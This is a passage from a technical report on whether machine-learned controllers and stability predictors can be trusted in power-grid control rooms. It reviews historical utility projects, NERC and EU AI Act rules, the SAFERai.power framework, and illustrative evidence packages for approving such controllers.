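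Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports a response about 20 percent faster than the current industrial application and a 70 percent improvement in the amount of generation tripped, both on PacifiCorp's models and data. It doesn't say how many cases these figures are based on or how often the controller failed. The laboratory also says the technology can cut the time to act from minutes to seconds, a much larger gain than the measured 20 percent. The report doesn't describe any action on the live grid or list any follow-on funding.

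European operators have published mostly research and development work on topology advice. TenneT, which runs transmission grids in the Netherlands and Germany, helped write the study of 1,000 simulated weeks. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) proposed a development process to shorten the time between research and deployment in control centres. *From L2RPN to the real grid* (Merz, 2023) covers the challenges of moving from competitions to real operation at Elia Group, which owns the operators Elia and 50Hertz. In an interview with VU Amsterdam, TenneT's lead data scientist described a "Control Room of the Future" as still in development.

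The German project *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* includes a stage that tests its agent on real grids, with a control-room recommender as a future aim. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with operators and built on RTE's simulation framework, found that existing methods struggle with realistic constraints. A talk on 15 September at a summit held by LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy foundation, described learned agents that advise dispatchers after a contingency. Those agents were also trained on a benchmark network, not on an operator's own grid.

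## Machine-learned security assessment in control rooms: the record so far

Dynamic security assessment (DSA) checks whether the grid would stay stable after each contingency on a list. Grid operators have considered using learned models to predict the result for longer than they have considered any other safety-related use of machine learning. Wehenkel, in *Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment*, traces the idea to the late 1960s, when the engineer Tom Dy Liacco proposed using statistical pattern recognition to assess security in real time. Operators' response to the idea since then is some guide to how they may treat a learned control policy.

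### How a stability predictor is trained

The accurate way to check a contingency is to simulate the seconds after it in small time steps and see whether the generators stay synchronized and the voltages recover. In 1997, according to Wehenkel, one such simulation of a large grid took a few minutes. A learned predictor moves this work offline:

1. Engineers draw several thousand operating states at random, with different loads, generation and lines in service. They draw more insecure states than occur in practice, because a sample of ordinary days would contain almost none.
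2. A program simulates the contingencies from each state. It labels the result "stable" or "unstable", or records a margin, such as how much more load an area could take before its voltage collapses.
3. A learning program fits a model that predicts the label from measurements. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flow through a corridor exceeds 6,000 MW. A neural network is often more accurate but much harder to read.
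4. Engineers test the model on states kept out of training, and preferably also on records of real operation.

What the predictor can be used for depends on when its measurements are taken. It can use measurements from before any fault to warn a dispatcher that the grid would not survive one in its present state, and the dispatcher has time to check. If the measurements come from just after a fault, the predictor can trigger load shedding, but nobody has time to check the prediction first.

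### Missed dangers and false alarms

A predictor misses a danger when it calls an unstable state stable, and raises a false alarm when it calls a stable state unstable. Accuracy weights both errors equally, so it is a poor measure when unstable states are rare. If 100 of 10,000 states are unstable, a predictor that calls every state stable is 99% accurate but misses all 100.

| Predictor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
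|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "stable" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Cautious about raising alarms | 20 | 80 | 20 | 99.0% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 95 | 5 | 297 | 97.0% |

The second predictor is 99 percent accurate but misses four out of five dangerous cases. The third is the only one worth having, even though it has the lowest accuracy and three quarters of its alarms are false.

Which balance is right depends on what each error costs. If $p$ is the probability that a state is unstable, $C_M$ the cost of a missed danger and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when

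$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the predictor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. In *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021) take this difference in severity into account when choosing between decision trees.

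The predicted probability also has to fit the conditions in service. If half the training states were unstable but only 1 percent of states in service are, a state that the model rates as 50 percent likely to be unstable has a real probability of about 1 percent, assuming that the stable and unstable states in training each resemble those in service. Unless the developer corrects for the difference in rates, the model will raise far too many alarms.

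### What utilities did with the method

The projects below are the better-documented ones. None is a clear case of a learned predictor in routine use in a control room.

| Project | What the model did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EDF, France, from 1990 | Informed engineers' studies | Offline studies |
| Hydro-Québec, James Bay corridor, 1990s | Reproduced existing stability limits | Offline study |
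| Hydro-Québec, Churchill Falls, early 2000s | Suggested settings for an automatic scheme | Offline study that led to new rules |
| Crete, from 1999 | Advised dispatchers on request | Pilot in a control centre |

In early 1990, Électricité de France (EDF), which then ran the French grid, began a feasibility study with the University of Liège on the stability of a large power station after a short circuit. On a simplified version of the problem, an ordinary decision tree was wrong in 3.3 percent of cases. A "fuzzy" tree, in which a state close to a branching threshold follows both branches with different weights, was wrong in 1.3 percent. About 9 percent of the training states fell below the stability threshold, so a tree that classified every state as stable would have been wrong about that often. The published error rates don't separate missed dangers from false alarms.

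A second French study predicted how much each of 26 contingencies would reduce the voltage margin in Brittany. For the loss of one 400 kV circuit, a decision tree used only two inputs, the reactive power reserve at a nearby plant and whether the parallel circuit was in service. Its errors had a standard deviation of 44 MW in a region with a load of 5,000 to 7,700 MW, which is a good result for so simple a rule. However, the team had drawn 13,513 random states and kept only 5,000, because the power-flow calculation failed on the rest. Some of the discarded states were probably impossible, but others may have been close to voltage collapse, where a predictor is most needed.

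Wehenkel (1997), in *Automatic Learning Applications to DSA*, reports that EDF was using the method "in real field studies". Wehenkel also wrote that year that there were "still no large-scale industrial applications". Both statements can be true if engineers used the method for studies but dispatchers did not have it in the control room.

Hydro-Québec sends power south from its James Bay plants over long 735 kV lines, and stability limits how much power the lines can carry. Researchers generated 12,500 states with up to six lines out, trained a decision tree on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 2,500. The tree misclassified about 4 percent of the test cases, and a neural network misclassified 2.4 percent. Of 1,622 clearly unstable states, the tree classified 30 as stable. It also missed 23 marginally unstable states and raised 52 false alarms.

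Engineers could read the tree's rules. For example, with 12 voltage-support devices in service, it treated any flow above 8,761 MW through the corridor as unstable. But the labels came from limit tables that the utility's engineers had worked out by hand and put on the control-room computer. The error rates therefore measure how well the tree copied those tables, not how well it predicted the grid's behaviour.

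The test also had an unusual mix of states, since about two thirds of the database was unstable. If the test set had the same mix, the tree raised false alarms on about 6.6 percent of stable states. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 states in service were unstable, the tree would catch about 97 of them and raise about 650 false alarms, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. The false alarm rate in service could well be lower, because everyday states are probably further from the limit than randomly drawn ones.

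Hydro-Québec's later project, at the 5,500 MW Churchill Falls plant, came closer to automatic control. The plant has a remedial action scheme, which takes a preset corrective action when it detects a defined grid condition. If two parallel lines fail and the remaining line loses its series capacitors, the scheme disconnects up to eight generators to keep the grid stable. The existing rule based that number only on the transfer margin.

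The engineers took 10,000 snapshots of the real grid from 1997 to 2001, kept about 4,600, and ran 13,000 simulations to find the smallest number of generators that would have been enough to disconnect in each case. The existing rule disconnected 2.69 more than necessary on average. A regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class, reduced the excess to 1.01 using 7 of 236 candidate measurements. Because disconnecting too few generators is far worse than disconnecting one too many, the engineers added 0.45 to each prediction and rounded up.

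The engineers wrote a rule by hand that used the flow as well as the margin, and it reduced the excess to 1.48. About 70 percent of the improvement was therefore possible without a learned rule.

Huang, Vanier and colleagues state that "new operation rules have thus been established", but Huang, Harrison and Vanier (2004) still describe the work as ongoing. Neither statement shows whether the new rules ran in the live scheme, or for how long. Even if they did, the scheme would have followed fixed rules that engineers had already read and simulated.

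The clearest case of a learned predictor in a control centre comes from CARE, a European project for island grids with a lot of wind power, which began a pilot on Crete in May 1999. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the prototype was connected to the control centre's live database. Dispatchers could use it to predict how far the frequency would fall, in each of the next 48 hours, after the loss of a large gas turbine or a short circuit near the wind farms. The prototype advised dispatchers but took no control actions itself.

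The team trained its models on 1,844 simulated states and tested them on 921 others. A state counted as insecure if the frequency would fall to 49 Hz or below. For the short circuit, the decision tree missed 2.6 percent of insecure states and raised false alarms on 1.9 percent of secure ones. The neural network missed 2.9 percent and raised false alarms on 4.4 percent. About 42 percent of the training states were insecure, so converting these rates into alarms per week requires knowing how often the real grid was insecure.

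Some further evidence came from a real event on 23 June 1999, when a gas turbine producing 17 MW tripped and the frequency fell to 49.46 Hz. CARE had predicted 49.4 Hz, but for the loss of a 25 MW steam unit with different controls, so the close match is weak evidence of accuracy. The island's generating units tripped 66 times that year up to the evaluation, including some trips before the pilot began. Comparing predicted and measured frequency for every trip during the pilot would have been a much better test.

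A successor project, MORE CARE, added suggestions for making an insecure state secure (Peças Lopes, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2002, *Dynamic security evaluation functions in the more care project*). These accounts come from the projects themselves, so they can't show whether dispatchers kept using the predictors after the funding ended.

Researchers have also used American and Canadian utilities as test cases. One study, again offline, trained decision trees for the lines between British Columbia and the Pacific Northwest, using simulated contingencies and 200 snapshots from planning models for the summer of 2013. The evidence from all these projects does not show that control rooms in general rely on learned stability predictors.

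### The position in 2025

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for utilities, mainly in the United States. Its slides, *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), describe AI in the energy industry as having good ideas but a "generally low level of maturity and adoption". They include a security predictor that uses a graph neural network to compute indices of voltage, frequency and angle stability from synchrophasors, which are precisely timed measurements of voltage and current from across the grid.

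EPRI presents this as research and gives no accuracy figures. In its slides, EPRI describes the predictor as independent of the network model. The predictor does run without one, but its training data come from dynamic simulations, which need one. If that model is as wrong as the model of the western American grid was in 1996, the predictor will learn its errors.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 percent of the Texas load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists its machine learning work at the time: forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads, and a tool, still in development, for finding errors in market prices. None of these assesses stability, and ERCOT's table of potential applications doesn't include predicting stability after a contingency. The closest entry is a faster way to calculate secure generator outputs.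 The existing calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to limit its real-time studies.

### Why adoption has been slow

In 1997 Wehenkel attributed the limited use of machine-learned security assessment to weak learning methods and slow computers. He said both problems had been solved and expected some large utilities to start using the approach more or less routinely. That has not happened despite nearly three decades of better methods and faster computers, so other causes must matter more.

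The best-supported explanation is that the grid keeps changing. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* notes that learned predictors often struggle with unseen conditions, especially changes in network structure. Shahzad (2022), in *Artificial Neural Network For Transient Stability Assessment*, cites a comparison in which the performance of three kinds of model varied considerably as the network's parameters changed. ERCOT expects to have to retune its models continuously for the same reason. On the Churchill Falls project, engineers discarded more than half of their snapshots, partly because the rule covered only the topology with three lines in service.

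The rules can be retrained. Wehenkel proposed preparing them weeks ahead for the expected topologies and refreshing them a day or a few hours before use, but someone then has to validate each new version.

Simulation can produce as many unstable examples as a developer wants, so the rarity of unstable states is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Making those examples realistic is harder, and *Data generation and model usage for machine learning-based dynamic security assessment* treats the quality of training data as an open question. Rarity is a greater obstacle to checking the finished predictor, since a control room may wait years for a real event that tests it.

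Faster conventional simulation has probably reduced the need for learned models. In *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, Su and Zhao (2024) put the time for one simulation at several to tens of seconds, and the time for a learned model's prediction at less than a hundredth of a second. If each simulation takes 10 seconds, 100 processors can simulate 1,000 contingencies in under two minutes, well within a 30-minute assessment cycle. An operator with that many processors gains little from a learned model's predictions.

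The same processors would need 28 hours to repeat the study for 1,000 possible states of tomorrow's grid. So learned models still have an advantage when there are many states to assess, and Bugaje and colleagues consider full simulation impractical in real time. There is no direct evidence here that an operator rejected a learned predictor because simulation had become fast enough.

ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to concerns about explainability. PNNL's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* also lists transparency and trustworthiness among the factors that influence adoption, and calls for results that people can validate. These concerns explain caution about neural networks, but not why decision trees, which engineers could read in the 1990s, also failed to spread.

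Liability has the least support as an explanation for the delay. ERCOT's table of barriers doesn't include it, though a utility may well fear the consequences of a blackout that its software failed to predict. The table lists cost, scattered and inconsistent data, staff without the right training, and security rules that restrict cloud computing. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* confirms that control-room tools in general are slow to deploy, so some of the delay isn't specific to machine learning.

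### From predictions to actions

A dispatcher can check a predictor's results by simulation before acting on them. If the predictor screens 1,000 contingencies and flags 50 as dangerous, simulating those 50 takes about eight minutes on one processor and exposes the false alarms. Any dangerous contingencies it missed are among the other 950, so the dispatcher should also simulate a random sample of those, as with any screening method.

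The same check works for a policy that gives topology advice. Letting a learned predictor do that check is less reassuring. Su and Zhao placed one inside a program that searches for the cheapest stable dispatch. Such a search tends to stop just inside the predictor's stability limit, where a small error matters most. They note that slight input errors can make a predictor classify an unstable case as stable, and they used formal verification to adjust the safety margin. The final dispatch still needs a full simulation because the verification covers only the predictor.

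A fast emergency controller has no time for such a check. The closest precedent is Churchill Falls, where offline machine learning produced a short rule for engineers to simulate before they programmed the scheme. This gives some support for using learning to design the settings of a fast scheme. None of these projects let a neural network choose the action during a fault, so they don't support that use.

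## What evidence system operators and regulators could accept

North American regulators already have rules for approving the class of grid automation that includes the scheme at Churchill Falls, but they have none for approving learned policies. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that the electric sector has no widespread regulation of AI, and they expect standards to lag behind adoption. A developer therefore has to work out which existing rules apply and what further evidence an operator would want.

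### Rules for automatic schemes in North America

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), usually known as PRC-012-2, is the closest precedent for a learned policy that acts without approval. FERC's order approving it, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), took effect on 27 November 2017. NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* allowed three more years, so the standard took effect on 1 January 2021.

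FERC quotes a definition of a remedial action scheme that refers to "predetermined System conditions" and automatic corrective action. A topology policy that only gives advice takes no automatic action, so the standard doesn't cover it. An emergency controller does act automatically, but the conditions that make a neural network act are implicit in its weights, and its owner may be unable to list them. The developer can remove doubt about whether the conditions are predetermined by putting the trigger outside the network. For example, a relay could detect when voltage has stayed below 90 percent of nominal for 0.2 seconds, and the network would then decide only how much load to shed.

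The owner of a scheme sends the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies before the scheme enters service. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer partly because it is less likely than others to have a stake in the scheme. Further duties apply once the scheme is running.

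| When | What PRC-012-2 requires | Difficulty with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | Review by the reliability coordinator, normally within four months | Nobody can check a large network by reading its weights |
| Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate | Analysis of whether the scheme responded as designed and helped | Replaying the inputs confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the action was right |
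| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | A corrective action plan | Retraining can break cases that used to work |
| At least every five years | Evaluation by the planning coordinator | The grid may leave the operating envelope much sooner |
| At least every six years | A functional test | The test covers very few of the possible inputs |

Under the review criterion that matters most for a neural network, the grid must stay stable and within its ratings and voltage limits, without a cascade, if any single component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake. The coordinator has the final say on what counts as a component. If it counts the neural network as one, it could require the grid to withstand any command the network can issue. This is the forced-action test described earlier, which requires no analysis of the network.

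The grid must also meet its performance requirements if a component fails when the scheme should act. A duplicate can solve this problem for hardware, but a second copy of the same neural network would make the same mistake on the same inputs, so the backup has to be a different kind of controller.

The standard waives both criteria for a "limited impact" scheme, which can't cause or contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act. NERC accepts an older category from the western grid as a starting point. That category covered only schemes whose failure to operate would result in the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation. A learned controller with small, physically capped authority could qualify as limited impact, which makes it a sensible first candidate for automatic action.

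Another NERC standard, CIP-010, governs changes to the computers that run the grid. The operator keeps a record of the installed software, open network ports and security patches. It has to authorize each change to that record and check that the change hasn't weakened the security controls. These checks concern cyber security, so a retrained network could pass them and still propose worse switching. HSI, a training company, points out in *AI in the Control Room* that NERC's cyber security standards were not written for AI that learns or changes often. New weights can also be loaded as a data file without changing the list of installed programs, so the operator should add a digital fingerprint of the weights to the record.

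NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is guidance and creates no obligations. NERC's standards are binding, but PRC-012-2, CIP-010 and the planning standard TPL-001-5.1 contain no test for learned controllers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, advises companies to fit AI into NERC's existing framework. This is workable, but the operator has to set the criteria for passing.

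### The European AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protected against manipulated training data and inputs. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans for handling errors and faults. Worst-case bounds and tests with false measurements are relevant evidence, but the article doesn't specify how large a violation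 is acceptable. The Act lets providers of systems used in electricity supply carry out the conformity assessment themselves, whereas PRC-012-2 requires an outside reviewer.

Which policies count as high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) offer an interpretation. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, three conditions must all hold:

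- The provider intends the system as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- The system helps to manage or operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, such as electricity supply.
- The organization using it has "critical entity" status under a separate directive.

Tools that only inform operators or improve efficiency are therefore outside the high-risk category.

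None of the draft's electricity examples is a policy that acts on the grid. The closest example is from road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By the same reasoning, an emergency controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse would probably be high-risk.

Whether topology advice counts as high-risk is less clear. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk systems includes one that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability. But the European Commission excludes a system that warns the control room of an impending outage, because the warning is one precaution among several and the system doesn't act by itself. Topology advice is closer to the outage warning as long as the control room runs its own N-1 check. If dispatchers came to depend on the advice to keep the grid secure,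 the argument for excluding it would be weaker.

Suppliers may have to meet the high-risk rules whether or not the operator is a critical entity, because the operator doesn't have to tell them its status and can require compliance in the contract.

Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the rules until they undergo "significant changes in their design", although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data would be a significant change. If not, a private operator could connect an emergency controller in November 2027 and retrain it for years without having to meet Article 15.

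### What SAFERai.power has published

On 6 August 2026, EPRI announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to assess the operational risks of AI in the electricity industry. The American Public Power Association lists 28 founding members, mostly utilities but also NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA.

EPRI's *SAFERai* page describes a framework that will sort uses of AI into tiers, with stronger safeguards where the consequences are greater or the system has more authority. It names four levels of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Topology advice belongs in the advisory level. A fast emergency controller could be in either of the last two, because the page doesn't define the boundary between them.

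Each important use would have a "risk file" covering its purpose, data, limitations, test results, human oversight, monitoring, incidents and triggers for reassessment. EPRI separates the provider's evidence about the product from the utility's evidence about its own installation, since a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. For a grid policy, the provider might supply the proofs about the neural network, but only the operator can show that the real grid stays within the operating conditions those proofs assume.

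The public material so far includes an outline and a timetable, but no tier boundaries, pass marks or completed risk file. Version 1.0 is due 13 to 18 months into the project, which would be late 2027 or early 2028 if the project began with the announcement. EPRI plans to release the full toolkit in 2028. NERC's membership doesn't make the framework a standard. Some founding members sell AI products that the framework could be used to judge. EPRI states that membership fees don't buy influence over the design, but once pass marks exist, a utility should still ask who set them.

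An operator that needs a method sooner could start with Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026). It takes a utility through five steps, from choosing a use of AI to selecting safeguards that match the consequences of failure. It is a planning aid, so a good result doesn't show that a particular controller is safe.

### Proof, independent limits or advice only

People who accept all the evidence in the earlier sections can still disagree about when a learned policy should be allowed to act.

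One position is that a learned controller should act automatically only with a proof that covers a bounded operating envelope. Random tests badly understated the worst overloads of the 118-bus dispatch networks, and showing a very low failure rate through testing takes an impractical number of clean runs. A proof avoids both problems within its envelope, and the control room can monitor whether the grid stays inside it. However, this rule would exclude almost every fast learned controller today, because nobody has certified one on a realistic dynamic model of a large grid. Supporters can reply that an operator has no duty to connect a controller before the evidence exists. A proof also depends on the accuracy of the grid model, and the planning model in 1996 was badly wrong.

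Others would accept thorough tests if independent limits and a fallback are in place. The industry already treats existing automation this way. PRC-012-2 requires studies, tolerance of malfunctions and an analysis of each operation, but no mathematical proof. Requiring more of learned controllers could also preserve rules that perform worse. At Churchill Falls, the learned rule disconnected fewer generators unnecessarily than the existing one. That comparison is limited because engineers could read both rules and predict where they would go wrong, whereas a neural network can be wrong across a whole region of grid states that no test included.

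The most cautious position is that learned policies should only advise. A dispatcher knows things that the policy's inputs may leave out, such as a crew working at a substation or a warning from a neighbouring operator. If the advice gets worse, the control room can ignore it and carry on as before. A topology policy can also shorten the dispatcher's list of possible actions without having control. Operators already tend to treat AI as advisory. Dziho calls AI a tool and not a replacement for operators, ERCOT describes machine learning as a way to give operators recommendations, and ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from a network of system operators, discusses it as decision support. These sources describe how operators use or plan to use AI, but they do not argue that automatic action would be unsafe. An advice-only rule would also give up any benefit from learned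 control in the first second after a fault.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether the fallback fails independently of the learned controller. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command in one fault out of 1,000, and a limiter fails to block one dangerous command in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through in one fault out of 100,000. But suppose both devices read the same voltage sensor, and in one fault out of 5,000 a bad reading causes both to fail. The combined rate is then about 20 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared sensor, so improving the neural network would hardly change it.

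If the grid can withstand every command that a limiter allows, the operator can rule out harm from those commands without a proof about the learned policy. People who want proof and people who want independent limits should then be able to agree, because the proof only has to cover a simple device and the grid around it. They still disagree about controllers with enough authority to cause a collapse. It is reasonable to demand proof about the policy for those controllers, because safety depends on the policy if the limiter permits harmful commands.

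Operators can check a proposed action before carrying it out only if there is enough time. If one power flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second, checking the action against 186 line outages takes about two seconds, which is fast enough for advice every five minutes. This check uses the exact grid state in which the policy proposes to act, so it can catch errors that a general proof or test suite missed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with fallback and manual conditions. In a sub-second emergency, however, a person must set any manual condition beforehand, for example by arming the controller for the afternoon.

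Operators and regulators also need to know who is responsible for an error. PRC-012-2 gives the scheme's owner a part in analysing each operation, but the supplier may hold the training data and the tools needed to explain it. Stewart and colleagues warn that AI creates new shared risks between utilities and vendors, and that some companies may not survive as long as their products. The owner should therefore hold the frozen network, its training records and the test program before the controller goes live. If the controller only gives advice, a dispatcher makes the decision, but blaming the dispatcher for accepting bad advice is reasonable only if they had the time and information to recognise it.

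### Two example evidence packages

Both packages below are invented illustrations. No rule requires them, and an operator would have to set its own figures.

The first is for a policy that gives topology advice every five minutes. A separate program runs an N-1 check on each proposal, and a dispatcher decides whether to carry it out.

| Claim | Evidence | Known gaps | Independent reviewer | Withdraw if |
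|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that fail the N-1 check never reach the dispatcher | The program blocked all 10,000 unsafe proposals in a test | The check shares the control room's grid model | Engineers from another operator | An unsafe proposal gets through |
| The policy causes no more loss of supply than "do nothing" | Contingency suite, unfamiliar topologies, severe weather and six months of shadow running | Only a sample of double outages | A laboratory with its own simulator | A monthly replay shows greater loss with the policy |
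| Dispatchers recognise bad advice | They rejected 188 of 200 flawed proposals in a training simulator | They knew that it was a trial | Human-factors specialists outside the project | They reject under 90 percent in a repeat trial |

If the program blocks all 10,000 unsafe proposals in a test, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 0.03 percent of unsafe proposals of that kind. The dispatcher adds less protection than the third row suggests. A dispatcher who knows that a proposal has passed the N-1 check may examine it less carefully, so the two safeguards aren't independent.

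The second package is for an emergency controller. A relay arms it when voltage in one area has stayed below 90 percent of nominal for 0.2 seconds, and the neural network then chooses which of six 10 MW feeders to disconnect. An older scheme with fixed rules sheds load if the voltage is still low after one second.

| Claim | Evidence | Known gaps | Independent reviewer | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
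| No command from the network can destabilise the grid | Simulations of all 64 feeder combinations in 50 grid states | States between those 50; errors in the dynamic model | Reliability coordinator | The grid's response differs from the simulation by more than an agreed amount |
| The older scheme still protects the area if the network errs | Fault simulations with the network off, and with each of the 64 commands | Both schemes use the same feeder breakers | Protection engineers from another company | The older scheme is out of service |
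| The network sheds enough load in the listed faults | Proved bounds on its output, dynamic simulation and hardware tests with delays | Very few real faults | A laboratory with its own simulator | Engineers can't explain an operation within 120 days |

The simulations for the second claim have to include cases where the network gives wrong commands, as well as cases where it is switched off. If the network sheds too little load, the voltage might briefly rise above 90 percent and then fall again. That would reset the older scheme's timer and delay its response by up to a second, which couldn't happen with the network switched off.

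Only the third claim depends on how well the network was trained. If that claim is false, the older scheme still provides the required protection. However, a controller limited to 60 MW may be too weak to stop a serious voltage collapse, and raising the limit would require repeating the simulations for the first two claims.

Both packages also need a named person who can disconnect the policy without asking the developer. The operator should test the disconnection before the policy goes live.

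### What to repeat after a change

Evidence applies to one version of the policy on one version of the grid. A change to either invalidates some but not all of the results.

| Change | What to repeat | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proofs about its output, the contingency suite, old failures, a new search for failures, fresh random scenarios and shadow running | Tests of the N-1 program, and studies that cover every possible command |
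| New line | Power-flow and stability studies, the contingency list, the operating envelope and the alarm for unfamiliar states | Proofs about the network's output alone, if its inputs and their ranges stay the same |
| Software update with the same weights | Output comparisons, response times and handover to the fallback | Proofs about the network, if the outputs still agree within the margin |
| Higher limit on the policy's commands | Every study that assumed the old limit | Proofs about the network's output before the limiter |

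PRC-012-2 requires a new review after a "functional modification", which includes any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors. Changing only a threshold, such as arming a scheme at 450 MW instead of 500 MW, doesn't count. The safer reading is that retraining a network changes the logic and requires a new review, because an engineer can predict the effect of a lower threshold, but retraining can change the network's response to any input. For the same reason, a developer could not convincingly argue that new weights are only new settings, or that retraining corrected an error.

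Frequent retraining is hard to reconcile with this process. The team in Jiangsu updated its agent twice a week, or about 100 times a year. If a coordinator reviewed one update at a time and took the full four months for each, it could complete only three reviews a year. The AI Act offers a possible model for a faster process. As adopted in 2024, it allows a system that continues to learn to change without a new conformity assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A grid operator could similarly approve a retraining procedure that runs fixed tests on each version and automatically rejects any that fail. Each version would still need to be tested on fresh scenarios.

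A new line can require a new policy as well as new studies. NERC gives the example of a power plant connected to a city by two lines, with a scheme that reduces generation if either fails. When the owner taps one line to supply another load, the scheme has three line sections to monitor and needs new inputs and logic. A neural network with a fixed list of inputs would need retraining after the same change, so the developer would have to repeat the work in the first two rows of the table.

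After a software update, the operator can run the old and new versions on 100,000 stored grid states and compare the chosen actions. If three actions differ, an engineer should find out whether the top two actions had almost equal scores or the update introduced a fault. The operator also has to measure the response time again, because an emergency controller that chooses the same action half a second later may no longer prevent a collapse.

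The evidence can also become outdated even if nobody changes the policy or builds a line. A new data centre may push loads above the tested range, or a power station may close. The control room should record how often the grid leaves the operating envelope and agree beforehand what rate will trigger a new assessment, even if the five-year evaluation is not yet due.
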